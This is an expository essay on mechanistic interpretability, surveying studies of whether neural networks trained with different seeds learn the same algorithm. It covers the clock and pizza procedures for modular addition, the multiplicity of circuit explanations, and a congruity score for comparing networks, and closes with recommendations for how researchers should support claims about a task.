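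The researchers then used gradients to rank the ten input variables by importance in each of the 82 networks. The paper lists nine different rankings, each shared by at least two networks. All nine put the variable that marks the end of the episode first and fuel second or third. The differences among them are modest, since even the two least similar rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.85. The paper omits rankings that only one network produced, and these may vary more.

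The rankings may also reflect differences in behaviour. The researchers averaged gradients over every state in the training data, including states the taxi never reaches, but the model checker established identical behaviour only in the states the taxi reaches.

Five of the identical networks performed differently on longer tasks. Their probabilities of completing seven jobs were 0, 0, 0.18, 0.94 and 1. An explanation of how one network completes five jobs could therefore correctly predict the behavior of all five networks on the original task but make wrong predictions on a longer one. The researchers did not test whether the importance rankings predict which networks fail.

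### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the networks arranged the numbers around several circles in activation space. On each circle, the number a is at angle wa, where w is a multiple of 360°/59 that differs between circles. The researchers described two ways to compute the sum from these circles.

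The clock procedure adds the two angles. Finding the coordinates of the combined angle requires multiplying the coordinates of the two numbers, which a Transformer can do through attention, the mechanism that mixes information between positions in the input. Each possible answer c gets the score

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour face, 11 + 2, 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 all make 1, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the direction of the midpoint gives the answer. The network can find it using only addition and absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLU neurons. The score is

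pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If two numbers are exactly opposite, such as 1 and 7 on a clock face, the midpoint is at the centre and gives no direction. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly opposite, so a network needs several circles that arrange the numbers differently.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to distinguish the procedures. Gradient symmetry compares how small changes to each of the two inputs affect the output, and is close to 1 for the pizza procedure. Distance irrelevance is high if the correct answer's score does not depend on how far apart the two numbers are, as in the clock procedure.

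| | Network with constant attention | Network with learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |
| Procedure that fits best | Pizza | Clock |

They then varied how far attention could depend on the inputs. One-layer networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza procedure to the clock as attention became more flexible, and wider networks needed more flexibility to switch. Some networks may have used the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Because the choice of procedure depended heavily on the architecture, the experiment is weaker evidence about networks that differ only in their seeds.

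Most of the networks may have used neither procedure. Only 34% of the accurate one-layer Transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. That is hard to reconcile with these percentages, unless many of the networks that failed the test had approximately circular embeddings.

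### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and pizza networks run the same algorithm. They grouped neurons by the value of w they respond to, and studied each group as a whole. Before the non-linear step, a typical first-layer neuron computes

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the group encodes only the sum of the two points on the circle, which is the pizza's midpoint multiplied by two. If the shifts vary independently, the group encodes both points separately. Neither case produces the clock's combined angle.

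In hundreds of networks with constant or learned attention, the two shifts were usually almost equal. The researchers also analysed a "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues released and found the pizza's disc-shaped arrangement in its first layer. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

This is strong evidence that the networks' first layers are similar, but their outputs still differ. When Zhong and colleagues kept only three circles, the pizza network lost accuracy and the clock network did not, so an explanation that predicts one network's errors would mispredict the other's.

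*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both networks more abstractly. Each value of w narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the network outputs the candidate with the most support overall. The number of values it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. On this account, the clock and the pizza are two ways to carry out the same algorithm. The abstract description fits more networks but predicts less about each one. For example, it doesn't predict which values of w a network will use or whether near-opposite pairs will cause errors.

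It matters most whether two procedures count as one algorithm when they fail on different inputs. For example, *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that only one of two learned sorting algorithms works on lists longer than those in training.

### Many explanations of one network

Comparing the algorithms of two networks is harder if the evidence does not determine the algorithm of either one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the evidence determines the algorithm of a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It is small enough that every circuit can be checked, where a circuit is a subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output.

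Each of 85 different circuits gave perfect answers on its own. The researchers then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 such interpretations per circuit, for a total of 45,543.

They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with the values from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, with a total of 159 different placements in the network.

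The problem was worse in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the benefit levelled off at about four gates.

These totals exaggerate the number of distinct mechanisms, because adding an irrelevant connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. It is more worrying that two different algorithms passed the same causal test. Méloux and colleagues point out that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is only to predict or control a network. But uniqueness matters when comparing networks, because two researchers could give different explanations of two identical networks. Different explanations therefore do not by themselves show that the networks differ.

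*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) removes unneeded parts of a Transformer and converts the rest into a short program. For 10 of 21 networks, the researchers got the same program every time they repeated the removal step with different settings. For the other 11, the program differed at least once. They also sometimes recovered the same program from two networks trained from different seeds, even though the networks' remaining circuits differed.

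### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what it is. They create variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task. They then compare representations to see whether a network is closer to its own variant or to the other network. Each of n rounds has two comparisons, one for each network. If s is the number of times that a network's own variant is closer, the score is

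congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two networks are as similar to each other as to their own variants, each network's own variant is closer about half the time, so s is about n and congruity is close to 1. If each network's own variant is always closer, s is 2n and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with known algorithms. The task was to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two based on counting, and generated 100 networks from each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting networks and counting networks.

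Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia language models on sentences where the model has to work out who received an object. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to certain GPT-2 models, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

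The method requires researchers to know which parts of a network matter for the task, so it can't replace the search for a circuit. It could also underestimate how much two networks share. If the variants stay too close to the original network, a network trained from a different seed could appear to use a different algorithm even when it uses the same one. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that two networks share an algorithm than a low score is that they don't.

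### Whether internals are arbitrary

In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas doubts that ordinary networks have features worth explaining. Training rewards correct outputs, but researchers interpret features and gradients, which the outputs only partly determine. An invertible transformation can make a layer unintelligible without changing what the network does, if later layers undo it. Srinivas concludes that internals are arbitrary unless training constrains them, and suggests adding constraints such as a preference for smooth functions.

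Function-preserving transformations show that different internal representations can produce the same outputs, but not that these representations arise at random in training. Some may arise more often than others if the network has a privileged basis, meaning that its non-linear step encourages features to line up with neurons. Srinivas considers the privileged basis an accidental structure that researchers should not rely on.

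Results from modular addition support the idea of a privileged basis. McCracken and colleagues found that, across architectures and seeds, each neuron specialises in a single value of w, whereas an arbitrary rotation would mix several values in each neuron. The evidence from language models is much weaker, since few GPT-2 neurons recur across seeds. A privileged basis also explains why a neuron in one network might have a simple meaning, but not why another network would have a neuron with the same meaning.

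A more direct reply to Srinivas is that some structure recurs across networks. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) proposes explaining this shared structure instead of the details of one network. Schiffman looks for a core, a small set of directions in a layer along which activations vary across inputs and affect the output. A network should keep its performance with only the core and lose it without the core.

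Schiffman trained three small Transformers on sequences of four possible states, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The networks' weights were almost unrelated, but each network had a three-dimensional core, and mean CCA between the cores was about 0.99. This is weaker evidence that the networks work the same way than it seems, because a linear map and a shift can take any four points in three dimensions that do not lie in one plane onto any other four such points. Two cores with one point per state each would therefore match perfectly, even if the networks computed those points in different ways.

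The results for language models are more informative. In six models from four families, a single direction in a late layer largely controlled whether the next verb was singular or plural. Reversing it after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Schiffman compared the same prompts' positions along this direction in different model families and found correlations of 0.62 to 0.94. A feature for grammatical number therefore recurs across these models, although earlier layers may compute it differently.

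Finer details vary more. Schiffman's three modular-addition networks all used rotations, but with different values of w. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in four seeds of a language model, but a structure associated with spacing went through a particular stage of development in only two of them.

Schiffman's results also complicate Srinivas's proposed solution, because a constraint can make a network harder to explain. Suppose a network needs a total score of 1 and can get it from any of 26 equally useful values of w. The sum of squared weights is 1² = 1 if the network uses one value, but only 26 × (1/26)², or about 0.04, if it spreads the score evenly over all 26. A penalty on squared weights therefore pushes the network to use all of them. When Schiffman continued training with this penalty, the core grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and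 the network used almost all of the 26 available values. Networks that use every value can't differ in which values they use, so the penalty may make networks more alike while making each one more complicated.

### What a claim about the task requires

To claim that a finding is a property of the task, researchers need to look for it in several equally accurate networks trained with different seeds and data orders, and report how many of them show it. *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025) supports its proposed algorithm by showing that the weights averaged over ten training runs reproduce the original pattern. A count is more informative because an average can hide exceptions. If three out of three networks show a finding, the true share of such networks that show it could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The lower limit is 74% for ten out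 of ten and 95% for 59 out of 59.

A finding that holds across different seeds and data orders is typical of one training setup. Researchers must also test different architectures, widths and training settings before claiming that it holds for the task in general, because changing the attention mechanism was enough to switch a network between the clock and pizza algorithms.

Researchers also need a repeat-measurement baseline for the whole analysis, including the search for a circuit, and they should state how specific their claim is. "Networks arrange the numbers in circles" could hold for many networks even if "networks use these three values of w" holds for only one.

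The explanation should also make predictions that could prove wrong in a new network. The pizza procedure, for example, predicts weak scores for near-opposite numbers. Researchers can check this without repeating the full analysis. These checks should include inputs unlike the training data, since the taxi networks were indistinguishable on five jobs but not on seven.
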